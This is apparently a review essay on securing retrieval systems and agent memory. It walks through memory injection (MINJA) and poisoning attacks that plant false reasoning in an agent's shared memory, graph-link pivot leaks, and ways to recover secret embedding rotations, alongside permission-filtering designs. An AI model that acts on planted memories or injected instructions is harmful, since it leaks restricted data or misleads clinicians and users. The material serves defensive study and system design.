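An agent's saved memory is also a retrieval index, and researchers disagree about attacks on it for similar reasons. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on a memory that many users share. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions, but some of those questions include a false explanation, for instance that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent reasons from the explanation and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats this with shorter and shorter explanations, until the saved record looks like a normal question with false reasoning attached. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve that record as an example and look up the wrong person.

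On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries led the agent to produce the intended false reasoning, an outcome Dong and colleagues call injection success. Later questions about the victim produced the false reasoning 76.8% of the time. That rate ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, to 99% for a shopping agent that used GPT-4o.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, object that these tests were idealised, because a working agent would already have many legitimate records. Their attack on a health-record agent succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B when the agent's memory was empty. The rates fell to about 6% and zero when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records instead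 of three. The memory then held ten records, six legitimate and four from the attacker, so the agent was probably retrieving all of them.

Dong and colleagues had already seen part of this effect. On MIMIC-III, MINJA's success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100. It stayed at 89% on a second set of hospital records and at 98% for the shopping agent. None of those ordinary queries concerned the victim, which may explain why six records lowered the success rate more in the later study than 100 did here.

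The later study is also narrow. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. Their attacker sent two to four queries, while Dong and colleagues' attacker usually sent 15. Their agent retrieved records by edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another) rather than by meaning. Size alone gives little protection, as the attacks on millions of Wikipedia passages showed, though Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital's millions of records to make the attack very difficult. A patient whom staff have asked about for years would be better protected than one who was just admitted.

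According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a memory attack called Zombie Agents works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so a memory that removes duplicates would stop it.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive test would send the same planted texts and questions through four versions of one system: with chunking only, with a reranker only, with both and with neither. It would plant each text once as a short document and once inside a long one, with document and chunk lengths reported in the same unit. If the texts got through as short documents but not inside long ones, the remaining risk would depend mainly on who can add short documents to the index.

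Dahal and Xiong offer a way to score such a test. For each question, they save the answers from clean and poisoned search results, with and without a defence. They then remove the planted passages and ask again, to check whether those passages caused the false answer. A judging model checks whether each answer endorses the false claim. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question and no defence, 60 of 100 answers contained the attacker's answer, but the judging model classed only 35 as clearly endorsing it.

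The same problem may affect Nie and colleagues' figures. In their system without chunking, 33% of GPT-4o's answers to Natural Questions items under the PoisonedRAG attack counted as correct, and 88% counted as successful attacks. If both rates cover the same questions, at least 21% of the answers counted as both.

The test would also need current models, reworded questions and collections with different amounts of genuine evidence. A test of agent memory should start from a realistic history that includes records about the victim. Most importantly, the test should use attacks adapted to the pipeline, since a pipeline that stops only older attacks may still fail against an attacker who has prepared for it.

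## The cases for checking permission before and after the search

Chunking and reranking may stop a forged travel policy, but only a separate permission check can keep the salary memo from an intern. Engineers disagree about where that check belongs. Post-filtering searches all chunks and then drops those the user isn't allowed to read. Pre-filtering searches only the chunks the user is allowed to read. A third design, partitioning, gives a separate index to each role or tenant (a customer or department whose data must be kept apart in a shared system).

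Suppose an intern asks about pay and the system passes only the best match to the model (k = 1). The salary memo scores 1.00, the travel policy 0.96 and the canteen menu 0.60. A post-filtering system retrieves the memo, finds that only human resources may read it and drops it, so the model gets no document. A pre-filtering system excludes the memo before the search and returns the travel policy. A separate index for interns also returns the travel policy, because it doesn't contain the memo.

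All three designs keep the memo from the intern, but post-filtering also withholds a document that everyone may read. That matters more if the document is, for example, a travel policy that lists daily allowances, which might answer part of the question. If the document has nothing to do with pay, an empty result may be better than an answer based on it.

### The case for checking afterwards

Post-filtering is the most common approach, according to the documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system. The application searches the vector database with the question, uses the authorization system to check the user's permission for each document returned, and passes only the permitted documents to the model. In OpenFGA's example, a search returns three documents for a user called Carl. One batch request checks all three, and only a product roadmap passes.

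Checking permissions after the search works with any vector database, because the database does not need to store or enforce them. The rules stay in one place, where they can include folder inheritance, group membership and expiry dates. The application can also check permissions in the source system, such as SharePoint, at query time instead of relying on a copy that may be out of date.

Pre-filtering is harder when permissions are complicated. With OpenFGA, the application first requests the ID of every document the user may read, then sends that list to the database as a filter. OpenFGA recommends this for users who can read relatively few documents. For an employee who may read a million, the list becomes unwieldy. A system can avoid the list by storing the permitted groups beside each chunk, as the SharePoint pipeline does, but the filter then depends on a copy of the permissions, which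 can become outdated.

Descope, which sells authorization software, calls post-filtering the most robust and scalable approach. It argues that a vector database slows down when it has to find the nearest chunks and satisfy complicated access rules at the same time. Descope stands to gain from the use of a separate authorization service, but database researchers have also found that the slowdown occurs for some users.

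### How many candidates a post-filter needs

A simple model shows when post-filtering runs short. Suppose a user may read a share p of all chunks, and each search result is readable with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the top-k results include at least one forbidden chunk is

1 − p^k

If a user may read 90% of chunks, a top-5 search returns at least one forbidden chunk 41% of the time, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. To keep k readable chunks, the system has to fetch k/p candidates on average, where p is the fraction of chunks the user may read. For a user who may read 5% of chunks, it has to fetch 5/0.05 = 100 candidates on average to keep five.

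OpenFGA advises fetching two to three times as many candidates as the model needs. The last column of the table shows how often three times as many, or 15 candidates, would be enough.

| Share the user may read | Top 5 include a forbidden chunk | Average candidates needed to keep 5 | 15 candidates include 5 readable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 6 | almost always |
| 50% | 97% | 10 | 94% |
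| 20% | almost always | 25 | 16% |
| 5% | almost always | 100 | less than 0.1% |

The usual advice is therefore sound for people who are allowed to read half the collection or more, but it fails badly for contractors, interns and anyone else with narrow access. With 100 candidates, a user who can read 5% of the collection would still get fewer than five readable chunks in 44% of searches. The system would have to fetch about 180 candidates to find at least five readable chunks in 95% of searches.

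Real searches depart from this model because documents on the same subject tend to have similar permissions. An engineer who asks about engineering will mostly match documents that engineers may read, so the filter removes little. An intern who asks about pay will match the restricted salary memo. If the memo has ten chunks with the same access list, they may take the first ten places, and the chunks ranked below them are likely to come from other restricted personnel files.

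The shortage therefore mainly affects questions close to restricted material, and an average over all queries would hide it. Fetching a fixed multiple of the chunks needed wastes effort on most questions and still returns too few for the rest. It would be better to keep fetching until the search finds enough chunks the user is allowed to read or reaches a limit.

A short result can also suggest that a restricted document exists. If an assistant normally cites five documents but cites none when the intern asks about redundancies at one office, the intern may guess that there is a restricted one on that subject. Pre-filtering mostly avoids this, because documents the intern can read fill the results instead.

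### Two meanings of exposure

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 studies of RAG defences in *Protection Is Not One Event* and concluded that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking early. Citing Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), they write that systems that retrieve first and check afterwards expose unauthorized context in 86.1% of queries.

Liu, Wang and colleagues do not specify whether "expose" means that forbidden chunks reached the filter or the model. If the chunks reached only the filter, the figure counts the queries on which the filter had something to remove. If they reached the model, the filter failed most of the time.

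The first meaning is more likely. Namboothiri requires authorization before a chunk can become a candidate, and lists "semantic overfetch" among the ways that authorization can fail. By that standard, a forbidden chunk on the candidate list is already a violation, even if the filter then drops it. The size of the figure also fits this meaning. Under the independence model, if a user may read two thirds of the chunks, about 87% of their top-5 searches would retrieve at least one forbidden chunk, even if the filter then removed every one. The 86.1% is therefore poor evidence that post-filtering lets forbidden text reach the model.

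Even so, a forbidden chunk can leak before the filter drops it, because the application may write it to a log or save it in a cache. If another company runs the reranker, and reranking happens before the permission check, that company receives the salary memo. An operator who uses post-filtering should put the check directly after the search, although the system then has to check more chunks than it would after reranking.

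A study of personal assistants gives better evidence for checking permission before ranking. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, describes an assistant that talks with several people and labels each memory with those who were present when it was recorded. The assistant may use a memory only if everyone in the current conversation is entitled to it. In Liu's simulation of 10,000 conversation histories, none of the 200,000 prompts assembled under this rule contained a forbidden memory, whereas 82% of those assembled by relevance alone did.

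The rule also raised Recall@5, the share of relevant permitted memories that appear in the top five, by 0.30 in Liu's measurements. Without the rule, forbidden memories about other people had taken up places in the top five, just as the salary memo does when k = 1. The gain shows how much forbidden material can crowd out what the user is allowed to see, but it is not evidence that post-filtering leaks, because the comparison was with a search that had no permission check.

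### The case for a rule in the database

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission decisions should be deterministic and made outside the language model, unlike proposals to have embeddings or a model enforce permissions. It would apply these decisions before the search. One practical reason is that a company may have many programs that query the same index. If each program has its own filter, a mistake in any of them can leak documents, whereas a rule in the database can cover them all.

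*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. The first kept embeddings and metadata in separate tables and combined the results in application code. The second kept everything in one PostgreSQL database table and used a single query to search by similarity and filter by tenant, permitted users, category and date. Across 1,000 queries, 0.2% leaked another tenant's documents in the first design and none did in the second.

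That is two leaks against none, a difference that could easily be chance. The 0.2% is also not an estimate of how often real systems leak, because Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the bugs that caused the leaks. The argument for the second design therefore has to be based on how it works.

That argument has a weakness too. Row-level security in PostgreSQL lets an administrator attach a rule to a table so that the database applies it to every ordinary query. But the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print has the tenant and user conditions in its own text. A programmer who left those two lines out would get everyone's documents, which is the kind of mistake the design is supposed to prevent. A company that wants the full benefit should attach the rule to the table and make sure that the application's database account cannot bypass it.

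A permission rule moved into the database may still act as a post-filter. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) classes row-level security on a shared vector index as post-filtering, because PostgreSQL searches the index first and then removes the rows the user may not read. This improves security because the forbidden rows never leave the database, but the user may still get too few results. Budigi and Sirigiri measured speed and leakage but not recall, the share of the best permitted matches that a search finds.

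Their speed results do favour a single query. With a date filter, a typical search took 0.75 milliseconds as a single query and 9.63 in the two-table design. With all the conditions combined, the times were 0.25 and 0.43 milliseconds. Without any filter, the two were equally fast. Both designs ran on PostgreSQL, so these figures give no comparison with a specialised vector database, which Budigi and Sirigiri still recommend for large collections of older documents that people rarely filter.

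In *Securing the Agent* (2026), Arceo and Narsing tested more directly where the check should run by comparing client-side and server-side designs, each with and without a permission gate. They gave three invented tenants 100 documents each and used 300 questions aimed at another tenant's documents, such as a finance employee's request for engineering files. The survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues cites this work and that of Budigi and Sirigiri as evidence that permission rules inside the database eliminate leaks between tenants. But 300 documents is a very small collection, and the tenants' documents overlapped in topic only to a controlled degree.

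### What pre-filtering costs

Pre-filtering is difficult for graph searches such as HNSW, because the links between points don't take permissions into account. If the search skips forbidden points, most paths are blocked for a user who may read 5% of the collection, and the search may stop before it reaches the best readable chunk. Letting the search pass through forbidden points without returning them keeps the paths open, but most of the search time then goes to chunks that will be discarded.

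Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, give a formula for the wasted work. For a given role and index, they define an inflation factor:

λ = number of vectors in the index / number of those that the role may read

They round λ up to a whole number. HNSW's list of the best candidates found so far has to become λ times as long to find the same number of readable results. If e is the normal length of the list and n the number of vectors in the index, the estimated cost of a search is

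a × log n + b × λ × e + c

where a, b and c are constants measured on the machine. The size of the index affects the cost only through a logarithm, but λ multiplies the main part of the work. A top-5 search normally keeps 25 to 50 candidates. For a user who may read 5% of the index, λ is 20, and the list grows to between 500 and 1,000.

Keeping the short list instead would lower recall, which can also be dangerous. Han and colleagues point out that missing an authorized record in a clinical search could change a treatment decision.

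Some newer indexes build the filter into the graph. Filtered-DiskANN adds links based on labels, so a search can stay near matching points. ACORN gives each point a longer list of neighbours, so the readable points remain connected when the search ignores the others. Both can handle any kind of label, such as a colour or a price. Han and colleagues argue that these indexes therefore miss a useful pattern in permissions, since a company has a small and fairly stable set of roles whose read permissions overlap a lot.

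Pre-filtering is easier when a user can read very few chunks. If a contractor can read only 400, the system can skip the graph and compare the question with all of them, which is fast and misses nothing. Pre-filtering is therefore hardest when a user can read too many chunks to scan but too small a share of the index for the graph to work well.

### Separate indexes

A separate index avoids these problems because the user may read everything in it. The search needs no filter and can keep its normal short list. Separate indexes also need little extra storage when the tenants are different companies, since such tenants have few documents in common. Amazon's guidance for systems with many tenants emphasises separate indexes or filters on namespaces (labelled sections of one index), according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025).

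The protection covers only the index, though. Customers with separate indexes can still share a model server, and some servers save time by reusing intermediate results when two prompts begin the same way. The same survey describes experiments in which attackers exploited this reuse to recover large parts of other users' questions.

Within one company, separate indexes take up much more storage because roles overlap. If 30 roles may read the staff handbook, the company has to store the handbook's embeddings 30 times. In tests by Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. Splitting further, by user or by each distinct combination of roles, increased storage more than 50-fold but made searches less than twice as fast.

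The HoneyBee system looks for the grouping of documents with the lowest average search time, within a storage limit and a minimum recall set by the administrator. It puts some documents in several groups and others in only one. It relies on companies typically having tens or hundreds of roles but tens of thousands of users, and on roles changing less often than the people in them. A routing table records which set of groups covers everything a user may read in the least search time, and the system searches only those groups. HoneyBee was up to six times as fast as row-level security on a shared index and used 1.4 times the storage.

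Han and colleagues divide the data more finely, into blocks that each contain exactly the vectors that one particular set of roles may read. A hospital might have one block for physicians only, one for administrators only and one for both. Their program can then copy the shared block into each of the others, which takes more storage but keeps forbidden vectors out. It can also merge blocks, which takes no extra storage but makes some roles search through vectors they may not read. At each step it chooses the change that saves the most search time for the storage it adds.

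At query time, the system first searches the groups that contain only permitted vectors. It uses the results to work out how close a match must be to make the top-k, so it can cut short the search of a mixed group that has nothing closer. In the researchers' own tests, the full method, VEDA, was 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee, and a simpler version, EffVEDA, was 8 to 33 times as fast. On a standard set of one million vectors, EffVEDA also reduced the time needed to divide up the data from 1–22 minutes to 2–4 seconds.

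Those speeds are for queries in which each user has one role and all roles are equally active. Many employees have several roles, and some are allowed to read most of the collection. For these users, λ is close to 1, and Han and colleagues found that a single index with post-filtering is more efficient. They recommend partitions for users with narrow access and the shared index for users with broad access.

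These savings weaken security. HoneyBee's groups and VEDA's merged blocks can contain vectors that the user may not read, so the system still has to filter the results. A bug in that filter could expose restricted documents, which strictly separate indexes would prevent. A hospital might reasonably accept mixed groups for departments that share most of their files but keep psychiatric notes in a separate index.

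### When the search follows links

A permission check on the search covers only what the search returns. Some systems then use a knowledge graph, which links people, companies and other named things to the chunks that mention them. This can help with questions that need facts from several documents. But suppose the intern asks about the travel policy, and the policy names the head of human resources. The graph program follows that name to the salary memo, which mentions the same person, and adds the memo to the prompt.

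Thornton (2026) calls this a pivot in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*. The search applies the intern's permissions, but the graph program can read the whole graph and does not check those permissions again. Names are especially difficult because they usually have no owner. For example, a supplier that four departments use belongs to none of them, so there is no obvious reason for the system to stop there.

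Thornton tested this on 1,000 invented documents from four tenants, with an engineer who had clearance for internal documents. Vector search with a tenant filter leaked nothing. When the system also followed graph links, 95.4% of 350 ordinary questions brought in at least one forbidden item. On average, 16 of about 110 retrieved items were forbidden. Every leak was exactly two links away from a permitted chunk. The first link led to a shared name, and the second led from that name to someone else's document.

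The rate was 69.5% on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with departments as tenants. It was 8.5% on annual reports by 20 companies, grouped by industry. Thornton attributes the difference mainly to how densely names connect the tenants. Formal reports share fewer distinctive names across industries than office email does across departments.

A company cannot easily solve this by removing the obvious shared names. When Thornton generated the invented documents without deliberately shared names, 93% of test questions still leaked, because the software that recognises names also picked up dates, sums of money and generic terms. A better embedding model made the leaks slightly more common because it found more relevant chunks, which led to more names.

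An attacker can create more links by adding documents. Thornton describes four such attacks, which needed between 9 and 20 planted chunks. Every question in these tests caused a leak, but ordinary questions already did so 95% of the time, so an attacker would gain little by planting documents.

These figures count forbidden items in the prompt, not in the answer. In a test with three commercial models, names from the forbidden material also appeared in answers, though less often. The highest contamination rate was 0.32, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the invented documents.

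A second permission check stopped the leaks on all three collections. It compares the tenant and sensitivity label of every item from the graph with the user's own, and it added less than a millisecond. The user still got about 56 items, compared with 10 from vector search alone. The check also crudely removes all the shared names, because they have no tenant label. Thornton suggests labelling each name with all the tenants whose documents mention it, but has not tested this.

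Thornton calls this check "per-hop authorization", but it is a post-filter, because the program follows the links without restriction and then drops what the user may not read. So the system that leaked nothing used a pre-filter for the vector search and a post-filter for the graph. That combination seems best for other systems too. Pre-filtering stops forbidden chunks from taking up places in the search results, and a final check just before the prompt can cover everything that arrives by another route, including graph links, caches and saved memories.

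### When the labels are wrong

Both checks depend on the labels. In Thornton's paper, leakage stayed at zero when Thornton randomly changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, and also when an attacker forged up to 10%. The survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues cites this paper for the opposite claim, that defences for graph retrieval remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are randomly corrupted.

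Neither test was very demanding. The random errors affected sensitivity labels but not tenant labels, and Thornton attributes most of the protection to the tenant check. This explains why nothing leaked between tenants. The tenant check would not protect a salary memo wrongly labelled as public, which should pass both checks for anyone in the same company.

In the forgery test, the attacker labeled their own planted documents with the victim's tenant name. Those documents contain no secrets, and the false label should make them harder for the attacker to retrieve. The dangerous forgery is the reverse, where the attacker relabels a victim's document as their own. Thornton acknowledges that targeted forgery could defeat the check if users can set labels, and recommends that only the system assign them.

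Liu, Wang and colleagues found that filtering documents by permission before retrieval blocked unauthorized ones as long as the permission labels were complete. They then removed 12.5% of the labels and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The model copied protected passages word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases, so nearly every missing label seems to have led to a leak. Blocking unlabelled documents would have prevented this, but would also have hidden them from people entitled to read them.

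A second check does little good if it uses the same wrong label as the first. If the index lists the salary memo as public, the pre-filter will admit it and the final check will approve it. The final check adds more protection when it queries SharePoint directly, because an error in the copied label will not affect the result. It has to cover only the few chunks about to enter the prompt, so it takes much less work than a live check on every candidate.

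## The case for letting embeddings or a model enforce permission

A permission filter needs a correct label on every chunk, and many organisations don't have those labels. Reviewers usually label documents by reading them. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* that this is slow and inconsistent, and can't keep up with the number of documents organisations now produce. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) add in *ARBITER* that fixed labels are costly to update when roles change.

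Some policies also depend on what the text means. A hospital might let a billing clerk see the cost of a treatment but not the diagnosis in the same letter. Mu and colleagues describe systems that remove such details from a document and pass on the rest. Filters also can't stop a model from combining facts that the user is allowed to read. If an intern can look up a team's total pay and everyone's salary except the manager's, the model can work out the manager's. *Permit* (2026) gives such inference as one reason to enforce permission inside the model as well as outside it.

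### Permission as a secret rotation

Geometric access control builds permissions into the embeddings. Each policy, such as "human resources only", has a secret transformation. A trusted server computes a document's embedding, applies the transformation for that document's policy and stores only the result in the vector database. When a user asks a question, the server looks up the user's policies and applies their transformations to the question's embedding. The database can then rank documents without access to permission labels or the original embeddings.

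The simplest transformation is a rotation. Suppose the system rotates questions from human resources by a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), and leaves questions from other staff unchanged. The question about pay, (0.8, 0.6), becomes (−0.6, 0.8) when someone in human resources asks it.

| Restricted document | Original embedding | Stored embedding | Score for human resources | Score for an intern |
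|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary memo | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guide to pay grades | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Human resources gets the same scores as before, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The distance between the two documents also stays at 0.63. Search depends on these distances, but anyone who can read the database can also use them to tell which documents are about similar things.

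The intern's question still scores 0.60 with the guide because two dimensions leave little room to keep policies apart. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) note that independent random rotations keep scores between policies close to zero, typically within about 1/√d for d dimensions, or 0.05 for 384 dimensions.

Other schemes add an anchor, a few extra numbers that are the same for every document under a policy. Let M be the anchor's length, and let anchors of different policies be at right angles. Before the system rescales the vectors to length 1, the scores are

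same policy: q · d + M², which is at least M² − 1

different policies: at most 1

Every document under the user's policy therefore ranks above every other document if M² is greater than 2. But this guarantees only the order. If a contractor may read three documents and the search returns five, the last two will be forbidden ones unless the system also sets a minimum score.

A very large M causes a different problem, because rescaling divides every score by 1 + M² and so shrinks the differences in relevance. When Nouyep and colleagues set M to a billion, as one published program does, and used cosine similarity, the search found only 2% of the documents that belonged in the top ten. It still separated the policies, but the differences in relevance were too small for the computer's arithmetic to preserve.

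*Trans-RAG* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate scheme for organisations that want to search one another's collections without sharing plain embeddings. Each organisation has a secret key, which the program uses to shuffle the numbers in an embedding, add a little noise, compress large values and rotate the result. The program runs these steps three times. Across ten simulated organisations, the average angle between different organisations' vectors rose from 58.33° to 89.90°. Search quality fell by 3.5% on nDCG@10, a measure that rewards relevant documents near the top of the results. Questions transformed with the wrong key did no better than random retrieval.

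### What an attacker can learn

Nouyep and colleagues tested four schemes on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies: Trans-RAG, a scheme with anchors, a combination of the two, and DCPE, which encrypts vectors but still lets a server compare the distances between them. All 360 questions returned at least one forbidden document without protection, but none did under any of the four schemes. The protected searches also found as many relevant permitted documents as an ideal pre-filter would, though each policy had 400 documents, so the search never ran short of permitted results.

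The researchers then gave an attacker pairs, each with an original embedding and its transformed version. In the two-dimensional example, one pair is enough, because anyone who knows that (0.8, 0.6) became (−0.6, 0.8) can undo the quarter turn for every document in human resources. With more dimensions, the attacker needs more pairs and fits the transformation by least squares, the method used to draw a line through scattered points.

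The table shows how many pairs the attacker needed to reproduce at least 80% of the correct top-ten results. The three numbers in each cell are for embedding models with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions.

| Scheme | Pairs to recover original embeddings | Pairs to forge a question under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300, 300, 400 | 500, 1,000, 1,800 |
| Anchors | 300, 200, 300 | 300, 200, 300 |
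| DCPE | 300, 300, 400 | 500, 1,000, 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG with anchors | 200, 200, 400 | 500, 1,000, 1,800 |

An attacker who recovers the original embeddings can try to reconstruct the text by embedding inversion. Larger embeddings add little protection, because most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. In the 1,024-dimensional model, 291 directions held 90% of the variation. Combining two schemes didn't help either.

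The anchor scheme is the easiest to forge because all its policies share one rotation. An attacker can learn that rotation from documents they are allowed to read, and then needs only one pair from the target policy.

For the other schemes, the attacker needs hundreds of pairs from the target policy, which means knowing the text of restricted documents and getting their stored vectors from someone with access to the database. To use a forged question, the attacker must also bypass the trusted server. A former HR employee with a contact at the database company might manage this, but most interns could not. Nouyep and colleagues therefore present the attack as a test of how much protection remains once pairs leak.

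A standard clustering program sorted the stored vectors by policy almost perfectly, so the company that runs the database can learn which documents share a policy without any pairs. The clusters don't show who may read those documents. An ordinary filter with readable labels would reveal at least as much, so this matters mainly to customers who chose a geometric scheme to hide that information.

Other work confirms that a secret rotation offers limited protection. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) attacked a 192-dimensional rotation. With 50 known pairs, the attacker could rank the right document in the top ten of 10,000 in 92.5% of attempts, and with 192 pairs could recover the rotation almost exactly. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) notes that an attacker who can read the server's configuration files can take the rotation directly. Undoing the rotation made text reconstruction about as successful as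 on unprotected embeddings.

Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the keys regularly, so that an attacker collects fewer pairs for each one. This may help less than it seems, because an attacker who can match old vectors with new ones can reuse what they have already learned. Kurilenko's own scheme rotates only part of each embedding, with different keys for different groups of documents. After the keys changed, an attacker could still match more than 99.9% of the surviving records, using either the unrotated part or the length of the rotated part.

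Geometric access control therefore keeps searches apart about as well as a filter, and makes stored embeddings somewhat harder to read. It doesn't solve missing labels, because someone still has to assign every document to a policy before the server can choose a key.

### Language models as gatekeepers

A language model could judge requests without such labels. In ARBITER, an administrator describes each role in plain language, and a model reads this description with the user's question and decides whether to continue. The system adds the role to the question before searching, to favour suitable documents, and a model then writes an answer. A separate program checks the answer against the retrieved text, and the language model checks whether this role should receive it.

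Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER on 603 spells from Dungeons & Dragons, where a wizard may use some spells and a cleric others. The system should have blocked 261 of the 389 questions. With the best of four small open models, it made the right decision 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of blocked questions that should have been blocked with the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked. A simple filter that matched roles to labels had an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the answers.

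The scores are close, but most of the difference is leaks. ARBITER caught 91% of the forbidden questions and the filter caught 98%, so about 23 got past ARBITER and about 5 got past the filter. ARBITER wrongly refused about 35 permitted questions, and the filter about 32.

The test probably also makes ARBITER look better against the filter than it would in a company. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute the filter's errors to searches that missed permitted documents and to answers the model drew from what it had learned about the game in training. A model is much less likely to have learned the contents of a company's salary memo that way. A model that has learned the game has also learned roughly which spells belong to wizards, but it hasn't learned which clerk may open which file.

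Another approach uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a request. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that these numbers form separate clusters for different permission levels, and used the clusters to steer the model's answers. This cut permission violations by up to 86.5%. At best, a model that broke the rules on 10% of questions would still break them on about 1.4%. The method is useful as a second layer, especially against inferences that a document filter can't prevent, but that violation rate is too high for a system with no other protection.

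### A gate that ignores the question

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) proposes the opposite design. A fixed rule decides which documents a person may receive before any text reaches the model. It checks the person's role, the setting in which they hold it, the document's label and, for sensitive records, whether the person is responsible for that patient or employee. If any check fails, the rule denies access. The wording of the request is not an input, so rephrasing it can't change the decision.

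The researchers built an imaginary clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, and the gate matched the written policy on all 2,520 pairs of person and document. This mainly confirms that the gate works as intended, since it only applies rules that a person has already written.

The more informative experiment replaced the human labels with labels from six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and ran one of the models in two settings. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With these labels, the gate released documents in 9 to 64 cases where the policy forbade it and refused them in 26 to 100 cases where the policy allowed it, depending on the model.

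Better models didn't reliably write better labels. GPT-5.4 got the fewest role lists exactly right, while its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, got the most. But GPT-5.4 caused the fewest forbidden releases, because it tended to be too strict. When each model labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote of the five attempts didn't fix the inconsistency. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote led to 66 forbidden releases, more than any of its single attempts did.

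A single person set the correct labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. That can't explain why individual models gave inconsistent answers. The most likely explanation is that a document usually shows what it is about but not who should read it. For example, a nurse's right to see a chart depends on how the clinic divides its work, which the chart may not mention.

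The models also made mistakes when applying legal rules. The researchers gave them 214 cases based on court decisions under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model was right in 87.8% of cases, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues recommend letting a model draft the descriptive labels while an accountable person approves the list of readers. They haven't tested this combination. It would save less work than full automation because a person must still approve the list.

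### Why similarity is not permission

A similarity score doesn't depend on the user, which is why the salary memo ranked first for the intern too. Geometric access control avoids this by choosing the key according to who is asking. The choice of key determines the permission, and the similarity score is only used to enforce it.

Similarity is also a matter of degree, so using it to decide permission requires a cut-off, and a suitable one may not exist. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for semantic caches, which save answers and reuse them for similar questions. If a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every cut-off that admits the right match also admits the wrong one. For the intern's question about pay, the salary memo scores 1.00 and the travel policy 0.96, so no cut-off admits the policy but excludes the memo.

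Zhang, Yao and colleagues also point out that a better way of comparing embeddings can't recover information the embeddings have lost. The information needed to enforce permissions may never have been in the text. The salary memo, for example, contains no record that one of its readers moved to the sales department last week.

People can also influence similarity by choosing their words, as attackers do when they write poisoned documents. In a shared cache, an attacker can save a harmful answer under a question that closely resembles other people's. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes a direct fix, which is to reuse an answer only if the same user asked the earlier question and the two questions are similar enough. The system then reuses fewer answers and costs more to run.

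*Securing the Agent* gives the general rule for retrieval. For a question q, a user u and a document d, the system should return d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the relevance cut-off and P is the permission policy. Only the second condition includes the user, so no adjustment to the first condition can replace the second.

Arceo and Narsing's experiment supports this. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of questions aimed at another tenant's documents returned some of them, compared with none when the check was on. They also tried 90 questions with manipulative instructions, such as telling the system to ignore its rules. Those questions caused leaks 62% to 80% of the time without the check and never with it, because the check doesn't depend on what the question says. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds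 to answer.

Similarity can't represent revocation either. The memo matches a question about pay just as well after the person asking has left human resources. An administrator can revoke access by removing one entry from an access list. With a secret rotation, the server can stop using the key for that person, but if they have already learned the rotation, the company has to pick a new one and again transform every document under the policy. Liu, Peng and colleagues leave efficient revocation to future work.

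### Finding sensitive text that nobody labelled

Learned checks are more useful for finding documents that a person should review. Zainab and colleagues trained six classifiers on 16,000 US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, using the government's classifications as the correct answers. The best overall, the language model BERT, was right 89% of the time but missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

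Markings such as "SECRET" inside the text can make a classifier look much better than it is. One simple classifier scored 99% with the markings left in and 86% with them removed. Earlier work on the same archive didn't describe removing them, so its higher scores may not apply to unmarked documents, which are the ones a company most needs help with.

About half of the test cables were sensitive. If only 50 of a company's 1,000 documents were sensitive, BERT would, at the same error rates, flag about 43 of them along with about 77 harmless ones. Nearly two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms, but reviewing those 120 documents would still be much faster than reading all 1,000.

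A company can use such a classifier safely if it only adds restrictions. A flagged document stays hidden until someone has checked it, and a document it misses is no more exposed than before. *Authorization Before Retrieval* recommends using models to draft and review access policies and to find unexpected routes to a document, provided people remain responsible for the result.

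## Whether document metadata can be trusted

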